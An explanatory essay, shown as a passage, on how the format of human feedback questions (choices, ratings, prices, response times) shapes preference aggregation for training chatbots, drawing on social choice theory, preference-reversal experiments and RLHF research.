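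The study also shows that picking one winner per prompt can exaggerate a lead. The response in position A came first on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14. But A had majority support on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. With only three people per prompt, ties for first place must have been common, so the tie-breaking rule may account for some of A's lead.

Approval has the opposite weakness. If everyone accepts both dates, the developer learns that a chatbot may give either, but not which to give first. A developer who needs both kinds of information can ask people to mark the acceptable responses and then choose the best of them.

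### Ordinal and cardinal information

Choices and rankings provide ordinal information, which is information about order alone. In ordinal terms, Dana's ratings of 6 and 5 are the same as ratings of 7 and 1. Cardinal information also shows how the gaps compare. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for the same temperature, but if one rise is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is twice as large in Fahrenheit too. In the same way, a person's cardinal information stays the same if somebody replaces each of their ratings with

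a × rating + b

where a is any positive number and b is any number. For example, if a is 10 and b is 3, ratings of 1, 2 and 4 become 13, 23 and 43, and the second gap is still twice the first.

A developer needs cardinal information even when only one person's preferences matter. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 points. Model B is better on the other two prompts by 0.2 points each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall. The paper proves that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it has.

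The Bradley-Terry model does not reliably solve this problem. It infers the size of the gap between two responses from how consistently people choose one over the other. Consistency shows how easily people can tell which response is better, which can differ from how much the difference matters. For example, people will almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model assigns similar gaps to both pairs.

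Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary rating scales solve this, since a response rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. They instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, across more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The respondents reported that naming a price made each judgement only about 6 to 10% slower. In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the error message "#NAME?", and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both responses were accurate but one was more informative, and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

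A model trained on these prices predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The prices therefore contain a learnable pattern that the choices don't fully reveal. However, nobody actually paid, and the first model had the advantage of being tested on the same kind of answer it was trained on. Money also measures benefit well only if an extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much they have already spent.

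### Adding up different people's ratings

Whitfill and Slocum aim to serve only the developer's preference, so their theory doesn't have to weigh one person's benefit against another's. A developer who averages ratings from Dana, Eli and Farah makes that comparison, because averaging treats one of Farah's points as worth the same as one of Dana's. The developer can't tell from their answers whether the points are worth the same.

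Economists have long argued about whether one person's gains can be compared with another's. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recounts how utilitarian economists once judged policies by adding up people's gains and losses. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded much of the profession that this had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Economists then tried to work with only each person's ranking, which Sen points out is much the same information as votes provide. Arrow proved his impossibility theorem under that restriction.

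Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions still conflict when people give cardinal ratings instead of rankings, if one person's scale can't be compared with another's. If Farah's scale has no fixed relation to anyone else's, multiplying both her ratings by 0.01 changes nothing meaningful, so it must not change the result. But it shrinks the gap between her ratings from 6 points to 0.06, so the rule can't take into account how large her gap is compared with Dana's.

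To add the ratings, a developer has to assume how one person's points compare with another's. If one of Farah's points equals k of Dana's or Eli's, B leads by 6k − 2 in total, so B wins if k is greater than a third. The developer therefore needs a reason to think that Farah isn't exaggerating by a factor of three or more, but doesn't need to know k exactly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several assumptions about what is comparable, and each makes different rules possible.

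| What people's scales share | A statement that then has meaning | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Farah gains six times as much from B as Dana loses | Choose the highest total |
| Levels | Farah is worse off with A than anyone is with B | Choose the response that is best for whoever is worst off |
| A zero point | Dana and Eli are above the line with A, and Farah is below it | Choose the response that leaves the fewest people below the line |

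These assumptions are separate. Suppose Farah's ratings are all four points too low, so that on the others' scale her true values are 5 for A and 11 for B. Correcting her ratings raises both totals by four, so B still leads by four points. But the rule that protects the worst-off person now chooses A, because nobody falls below 5 under A, while Eli has only 4 under B. Comparing totals requires everyone's points to be the same size, whereas protecting the worst-off person requires the same number to mean the same level of benefit for everyone.

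Counting approvals avoids comparing how much better people find one response than another, but the count measures how many people are satisfied only if they share a threshold for approval. Dana might approve only of responses she finds excellent, while Eli approves of anything harmless. Approval may still be a reasonable way to vote, since people can disagree about what is good enough just as they disagree about what is best.

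Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even if both levels and differences are comparable, the available rules can't account for a range of questions about how benefits are distributed. For example, some people think a gain matters more when it goes to somebody who has little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding up benefits with such a weighting also requires a meaningful zero, which a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't provide.

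Developers can adjust people's ratings to try to put them on a common scale. One method sets each person's lowest rating to 0 and highest to 1. With only two responses, this removes the information that the ratings added. Dana and Eli would each give A a 1 and B a 0, Farah would do the reverse, and A would win by two to one, as in a majority vote. Whitfill and Slocum instead divide each person's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices vary. If Farah usually sees little difference between responses, her gap of six points will still stand out.

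Both adjustments assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. The standard-deviation method gives someone who cares deeply about most prompts the same overall influence as someone who hardly cares about any. Similarly, matching people's best and worst outcomes treats someone happy with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar, once each has what they want. These adjustments are doubtful as measures of benefit, but easier to defend as ways of giving everyone equal influence, much as each person gets one vote.

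### Exaggerated answers

A format that lets people express strong feelings also lets them pretend to have them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which two people rate a response 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third person answers honestly, the average is 5. If they answer 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. The median, or middle rating, is 6 in both cases, so exaggerating doesn't change it.

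Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly. The median is strategyproof in this example if each person's only goal is to bring the published rating as close as possible to their own. That is a plausible goal when rating one response, but respondents may care more about which response wins. In the table of ratings for A and B, both responses have a median of 5. If Dana lowers her rating of B from 5 to 1, B's median falls to 4 and A wins, which is what she wants.

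Averages are more vulnerable to exaggeration. If Dana and Eli both report 7 for A and 1 for B, A's average rises to 5 and B's falls to 3. Farah can't offset this because she has already given A the lowest possible rating and B the highest. When everyone exaggerates fully about two replies, average ratings pick the same winner as a majority vote, so the developer gains nothing by asking for ratings.

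People can still change the result by ranking dishonestly. Among the 23 people who ranked the blunt, warm and checklist replies earlier, the checklist won the Borda count with 25 points to the warm reply's 24. Nine people ranked the warm reply first, the checklist second and the blunt reply last. If two of them falsely put the checklist last, it drops to 23 points and the warm reply wins. They could do the same in a series of forced choices by claiming to prefer the blunt reply to the checklist, even though that comparison doesn't include the warm reply.

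Public leaderboards that rank AI models have the same weakness, because they feed forced choices into a Bradley-Terry model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used votes from LMArena to show that strategic votes, including votes on comparisons between other models, could raise a model by up to 20 places.

No change of rule removes the problem entirely. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that voters can sometimes get a better result by lying under any rule that always picks a single winner, accepts every possible ranking and can choose among at least three alternatives, unless one person dictates the result. With only two alternatives, majority vote is strategyproof. Some argue that voters seldom know enough about other people's preferences to manipulate a result, which may be true of crowdworkers who each answer a few questions. But a company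 that wants its model to top a leaderboard has good reason to learn those preferences, and Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on voters' ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

### Strategic answers in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies respondents who choose their answers to influence the final model. It assumes that each respondent values a model's response by a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth or length, and that the developer wants to maximize average welfare. The paper proves that two existing methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof, meaning that a respondent can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. Under one of them, a single dishonest respondent can cause almost the largest possible loss of welfare. In the paper's example, this person disagrees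 with everyone else and pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

Making a method strategyproof can also greatly reduce average welfare. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with n respondents, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/n of the best achievable average welfare. For ten respondents, that is 10%. The limit arises because such a method must either follow one person, whom everyone else may oppose, or choose between two fixed options, which may both be bad. This limit applies to the worst case, so a method could do much better when people mostly agree.

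A compromise is possible under further assumptions. The method estimates each respondent's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the model with the best worst-case result across the plausible medians. The developer must be able to adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. The most anyone can gain by lying then shrinks as each person answers more questions, roughly halving when the number of answers quadruples. The method needs many answers from each person, grouped by respondent, which pooled RLHF data doesn't provide.

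Another remedy is to collect less information. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers rules that hold a separate vote on each choice an AI system will face. If the developer records only which option each person favours, nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. The paper proves that such rules can be strategyproof, assuming, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, that the value a person places on an option is a weighted sum of its features. The drawback is that Farah's strong preference for B counts no more than Dana's slight preference for A. The developer therefore has to judge whether people are more likely to have strong preferences worth recording or to exaggerate weak ones.

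Payments could also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The simplest version pays for agreement. This may discourage careless clicking, but it also gives someone with an unusual opinion a reason to submit the answer they expect from the majority, which would hide the disagreement a developer wants to measure.

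### Signals recorded without asking

People can exaggerate how strongly they feel and may find it hard to put a number on it, so some researchers look for signs of a strong preference in how people behave while answering. The best-studied sign is response time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that in cognitive experiments, people choose faster when their preference is stronger.

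Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. A person gathers evidence about two responses, and a running total moves up or down at random while drifting towards the response they value more. The person decides when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this model to training data, with the drift equal to the difference in value, d, and the limits at +½ and −½. The chance of choosing the more valued response is then the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, but the time adds something new. Random movements cancel out on average, so the average end point equals the drift multiplied by the average time. If P is the chance of choosing the first response, the average end point is P − ½, which gives

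d = (P − ½) / average response time

The time is most useful when preferences are strong, because the choices are then nearly unanimous.

| Difference in value (d) | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time, compared with a choice between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

When the difference doubles from 4 to 8, the choices hardly change, but the response time roughly halves. Estimating d this way requires averaging several answers from one person or from people with the same preferences, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* assumes. People also differ in speed and caution, so a fast answer from Dana may not show a stronger preference than a slow one from Eli. Response times therefore raise the same problem of comparing scales as ratings do.

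*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each person's choices from fastest to slowest, which avoids comparing one person's speed with another's. It then trains a reward model to give faster choices a larger gap in reward between the chosen and rejected options. With simulated response times, this method needed 61 to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley-Terry training to reach the same accuracy.

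Response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on real data from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI responses and four people judged each pair. The workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took. Using the workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

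Agreement among the four workers improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement measures how many people share a preference, and they may all hold it weakly. If two of the four strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the method treats their preferences as weak.

Reading behaviour can also help predict which response people prefer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and used their webcams to estimate where they looked as they read chatbots' responses. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, models given only the text predicted people's choices correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 64% for a model that also used reading behaviour.

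The improvement is probably smaller than that. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all their data, including the choices they later used for testing. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data. Gaze was more useful for short responses, and mouse movements for long ones, which people had to scroll through.

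People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it. A long reading time can therefore mean that someone likes a response, while a long decision time indicates a weak preference between two responses. A single timer that runs from when the responses appear until the person clicks combines reading time with decision time. Layout also affects reading time, since people read the response on the left faster than the one on the right.

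These signals appeal to developers because few users rate responses. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1 to 3% for thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. But they warn that their work could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Users can ignore a rating button, but they have to scroll to read a long response, so a developer who records scrolling also collects preferences from people who chose not to give them.

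## Whether the question changes the answer

In the examples so far, people's opinions stayed the same while the answer format changed. Theories of aggregation usually also assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. But many psychologists think that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, two formats can give conflicting accounts of one person's preferences even when both record every answer perfectly. An aggregation rule will then count an answer as the person's preference even though it came partly from the question.

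### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Amount to lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

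In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from a single settled preference, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen.

The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. For 127 of the 173 students, this happened every time they chose the safer bet. When students chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. They had also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. Those who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as those who didn't, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

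Random mistakes don't explain it either. Suppose each person truly prefers one of the two bets but sometimes misreports that preference, perhaps at different rates when choosing and when pricing. If p is the chance that someone truly prefers the safer bet, the frequencies of the four combinations of choice and price determine p(1 − p), whatever the two error rates. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated 0.295 for the first experiment. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, so this model can't fit the data.

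Their explanation is that the two tasks give people different starting points. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win, such as $16, and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no number to start from and can compare the chances of winning directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. More people put a higher price on the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, but this did not affect their choices. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices. This time the students named the highest price they would pay for each bet, and reversals after choosing the safer bet fell from 83% to 51%. Asking for a buying price instead of a selling price may therefore have changed many of the answers.

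Students imagining bets might not take much care, so Lichtenstein and Slovic moved the experiment to a casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports 53 games that 44 people, including seven casino dealers, played with their own money at the Four Queens in Las Vegas. Players chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the long shot. They chose the long shot 255 times, and in 25 of those cases (10%) they put a higher price on the safer bet.

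Economists had reason to doubt these results, which conflict with their standard account of choice. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. But according to Collins and James (2015), the reversals survived their changes to the method. Collins and James add that Cox and Grether reduced the reversals in 1996 by having people trade in markets instead of naming prices alone, a correction that isn't available to people who judge chatbot responses.

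A person can give conflicting answers without having unstable values. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people ordered the same gambles differently when rating their attractiveness than when pricing them. Under certain conditions, the data fitted a model in which people valued the chances and prizes the same way in both tasks, but added the two values when rating and multiplied them when pricing. Suppose someone gives the safer bet 9 points for its chances and 2 for its prize, and gives the long shot 3 and 7. Adding puts the safer bet ahead by 11 to 10, while multiplying puts the long shot ahead by 21 to 18. People judging chatbot responses also have to weigh several qualities, such as accuracy and tone, so their ratings and comparisons could conflict for the same reason.

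### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether rating responses and comparing them yield the same preferences. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or compared two responses, with "equal" as a possible answer. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated response as the winner, and combined three workers' answers in each format. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did both tasks, the results differed for 58% of about 42,000 pairs. These percentages come from the paper's detailed results; its introduction swaps the two.

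| What the two formats recorded | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| A tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In most of the disagreements, the two responses tied in one format but not the other. Two responses that both earn a 6 tie on ratings, but someone who sees them together may notice that one is better. Reversals were much less common. When people's judgments produced a winner in both formats, the winners matched only 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

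It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the format, because 13 workers did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons. People also disagree within a format. Bansal and colleagues checked how well a fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of the other three, counting a tie in only one of the two answers as half a match, and got 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, so the two formats matched about as well as one worker matched the rest within a format. But combining three workers' answers should make them steadier than one worker's, so the format probably had some effect.

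GPT-3.5 did both tasks, so its disagreements don't come from differences between people. But its choice changed with the order of the responses for 47.1% of pairs. The researchers asked for each comparison twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie when the choice changed.

The format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from the same base model, Alpaca-7B. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model.

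| How people judged the responses | Gain over the base model, trained on ratings | Gain over the base model, trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Ratings | 5 points | 4.3 points |

Training on comparisons was about twice as helpful as training on ratings when the systems were judged by comparisons, but the two were almost equally helpful when judged by ratings. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the system trained on the same kind of data. However, the ratings-trained system led by only 0.7 points when judged by ratings, which is too small a lead to support that half of the claim. A developer who wants to know which kind of data to collect has to test the resulting systems, and the format of the test can determine which kind looks better.

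### The same experts in both formats

A better test has the same people use both formats. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three kinds of painting. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared the same paintings in pairs on each quality, choosing one or declaring a tie.

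The experts used the rating scale very differently, although all of them had studied reference paintings illustrating its levels. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The second expert had mostly sorted the paintings into two groups, so those scores give little information about the order within each group.

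The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a measure that is 1 when all experts rank the paintings identically and 0 when their rankings have nothing in common, their agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when Zhao and colleagues converted their ratings into comparisons of the same pairs.

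Some of this advantage may come from practice, because people always did the comparisons after the ratings. The advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements from each format. But the comparisons took about 108 hours of work, compared with 7 for the ratings, so a developer paying for people's time could have had about 15 people rate every painting for the cost of one person's comparisons.

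Experts sometimes changed their answers when the same pair came up again in the same format. Individual experts repeated their answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Position may also have influenced their choices, since every expert chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, and one did so 70% of the time. This might instead reflect which paintings happened to be labelled A. Showing some pairs again with the labels swapped would show which explanation is right.

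The length of a rating scale appears to matter less, at least for averages. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items, including summaries, chatbot answers and moral choices, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, taken in random order. The reliability of the group's average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. But averaging hides much of the students' disagreement, and these figures imply a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student.

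The students could also use fractions on every scale, so they could make distinctions as fine on the 0–5 scale as on the 0–100 scale. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the range of numbers, not the effect of allowing only a few answers. The scale mattered somewhat more when Li and colleagues compared the students' average scores with those of six AI judges. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. A developer who uses people's scores to check an AI judge could therefore reach a slightly different conclusion by changing the scale.

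### More agreement does not make a better question

Researchers often favour comparisons because people agree more when they compare than when they rate. This is a good reason when the disagreement comes from how people use numbers. For example, two experts may see the same difference between two paintings, but one scores them 5 and 1 while the other scores them 4 and 3. If they compared the paintings instead, both would rank the first one higher.

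But people can also agree because a question steers them all the same way. In the first betting experiment, choices split almost evenly between the two kinds of bet, while 88% of the prices favoured the long shot. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, people agreed on prices because they all started from the same large prize and adjusted it too little, so the higher agreement doesn't show that pricing is the better format. Similarly, nearly everyone would agree on which of two chatbot responses is longer, and a reward model could learn that very accurately, but it wouldn't learn which response is more useful.

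More agreement can be a bad sign when people's preferences differ. If half of users want blunt advice and half want warm advice, an accurate question will split them evenly. If 80% of them agreed, the question would be measuring something else, perhaps which reply has fewer spelling mistakes. To find out whether a question format measures what matters, a developer needs evidence beyond the answers it collects, such as which replies people act on, return to, or still endorse a week later.

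How people will use the chatbot can also help decide between formats. Users normally see one reply at a time, as raters do. People who compare two replies side by side may give weight to a difference that no user would notice. But comparing may also reveal an omission that harms users whether or not they notice it. The better format therefore depends on whether the developer wants to predict users' satisfaction or find the better reply.

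### Answers with no preference behind them

The bettors seem to have had reasons for both their answers, but some answers may not reflect any preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey questions at different times were only weakly related on several political issues. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway.

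In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing happens in RLHF, and that researchers should check whether answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They place answers on a spectrum from no preference to a genuine preference. Their examples come from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset, and in each one, the same person gave very different ratings to the same response to the same prompt.

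| Kind of answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Fault in the measurement | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen respondents |
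| Genuine preference, not fully settled | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 of them as showing no preference. They looked only at answers that had already conflicted, so this doesn't mean that most answers in PRISM express no preference. Some of the conflicts may also simply reflect which responses appeared together. PRISM participants saw up to four at once, so a person could reasonably rate a plain greeting highly beside three bad responses and poorly beside three better ones.

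The researchers tested wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. In a small separate survey that made minor wording changes, about 13% of people gave inconsistent ratings. Three pairs is a small sample, and the test depends on the researchers being right that both versions mean the same thing. Someone might sincerely think that one version of the reactor request sounds like sabotage and the other like engineering.

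Discarding the least consistent respondents can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of respondents rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But the measure itself may explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. A filter for consistency could therefore remove people who draw finer distinctions, along with people who are guessing. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

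Inconsistency can also carry information. If someone chooses the warm reply three times out of four, a reward model can reasonably learn that this person slightly prefers it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this inference, but argue that it doesn't apply when the person has no preference or when the answer changes with something irrelevant. For example, if the person chooses the warm reply only when it appears on the left, the share of warm choices depends on how often the developer put it there.

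### Checks that reveal a format effect

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an answer reflects a stable preference. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or check whether a person takes the same side on related questions. The betting experiments suggest a fifth test, asking the same people in two formats.

| Check | A problem it can reveal | A problem it can miss |
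|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question later | Guessing, carelessness and weak preferences | Any effect that is the same each time |
| Reverse the order of the options | A habit of choosing the first or left-hand option | Effects of the wording or format |
| Reword the question | Reactions to particular words | Effects of the format |
| Ask the same people in two formats | Preferences that depend on how people answer | A fault that both formats share |

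Repeating a question can be misleading if it is the only check. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times he was asked. He also priced both bets three times, asking 400 points for the safer bet each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. His preference was consistent within each format, but the two formats gave opposite preferences. A developer who had repeated only one of the questions would have concluded that his preference was settled.

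The developer can check whether order affects answers by showing each pair in both orders, either to the same people at different times or to two random groups. Suppose 66% of people choose the warm reply when it is on the left and 54% choose it when it is on the right. The average is 60%, so position shifts the result by 6 points in either direction. Randomizing the order keeps this effect from favouring either reply overall, but the developer can only measure it if the data includes the order each person saw.

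A test of two formats also needs to repeat questions within each format, because people sometimes change their answers even when the format stays the same. Suppose people give the same answer 85% of the time when they repeat a comparison, and their ratings put two replies in the same order 80% of the time when they rate them again. If both formats measured the same preference, all pairs were equally hard and the only errors were random, comparisons and ratings would agree about 82% of the time. Agreement of 60% would indicate that the format was changing people's answers. Half the respondents should start with each format, so that practice doesn't favour the second one, and the developer should report ties separately from reversals.

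None of these checks would reveal that people interpret a word differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently in every format. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing respondents about how they understood the question, or testing whether particular questions work differently in different groups.

Such checks cost money, but a developer can run them on a small part of the data. If they reveal a format effect, there may be no way to tell which answer is the real one, so the developer could show people their conflicting answers and ask them to decide. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 students who had played for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the interviewer showed how somebody could exploit them. A person who values the long shot at 550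 points could buy it at that price, swap it for the safer bet he prefers, sell that for 400, and end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. The other two students kept their answers and insisted that both reflected their true feelings. Even the revised answers are hard to interpret, because the interviewer pressed harder whenever a student held out.

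## What one answer per person reveals about average benefit

Suppose a developer has checked for format effects and found none, so people's answers reflect settled preferences. The developer then asks a huge number of people one question each, whether they prefer response X or response Y, and exactly half choose X. One response could still do much more good on average than the other.

To see why, measure each person's benefit from a response on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the Bradley-Terry formula describes each person separately:

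P(person chooses X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (benefit from X − benefit from Y)))

The number β is choice sharpness, which papers usually call an inverse temperature. It measures how reliably a person picks the response they value more. If β is 0, everyone chooses at random, and if β is very large, people hardly ever make a mistake. With β = 5, both of these populations split evenly:

| Population | Share of people | Benefit from X | Benefit from Y | Chance of choosing X |
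|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Second | 31.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| | 68.1% | 0 | 0.2 | 26.9% |

In the second population, the share choosing X is 0.319 × 0.993 + 0.681 × 0.269, which is 0.5. But the average benefit is 0.319 from X and 0.136 from Y, so X is better by about 0.18. In the first population, X and Y have the same average benefit. The developer also can't rule out a third population in which X and Y trade places and Y is better by about 0.18.

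The problem arises because the link between benefit and choice is curved. Raising the gap in benefit from 0 to 0.2 raises the chance of choosing the better response by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds only about one point. The people who favour X have five times as much at stake as the people who favour Y, but their choices are only about twice as far from an even split. If the link were a straight line, the average difference in benefit could be calculated exactly from the share choosing X. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other link, vote shares aren't enough to reliably identify the response with the highest average welfare, even when there are only two responses.

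### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average welfare this can cost. They adapted a measure from voting theory called distortion. Let W(y) be the average of everyone's benefit from response y. For a given population, compare the best response with what the rule chooses:

ratio = highest W(y) of any response / average W(y) of the responses the rule chooses

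The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population, even with unlimited answers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best response, while one with a distortion of 2 guarantees only half the best achievable average welfare, although it may do much better in most populations.

The ratio depends on where the scale starts. If everyone in the second population gained one more point of benefit from each response, their choices would stay the same. X's average would still be 0.18 higher than Y's, but the ratio between them would fall from 2.3 to 1.16. Distortion is therefore only meaningful if a benefit of 0 means no benefit.

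### The loss that no rule can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. Their proof extends the example above to many responses. One response is special. A minority gains 1 from it and nothing from any other, while the majority gains a small amount ε from every response except the special one. The sizes of the two groups are such that every pair of responses splits the population evenly.

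The developer's data then looks like a series of coin flips, whichever response is special, so no rule can do better than guessing. With 100 responses, a guess finds the special one 1% of the time. If ε is 0.2, the special response gives 0.319 on average and each of the others gives 0.136, as before. As ε shrinks, with the group sizes adjusted to keep every vote even, the ratio rises towards 2.53 because the curve is steepest near zero, where weak preferences have the most influence for their size. The proof needs many responses because with two, a guess would find the better one half the time, and the ratio in the example would be 1.4.

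| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion that no rule can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The unavoidable loss grows as people make fewer mistakes. Mistakes reveal strength of preference, since people make more of them when they care less. Someone who never errs always chooses X, whether the gain is 0.01 or 1. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. This gives a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. A rule that meets this bound may still deliver only 43% of the achievable benefit.

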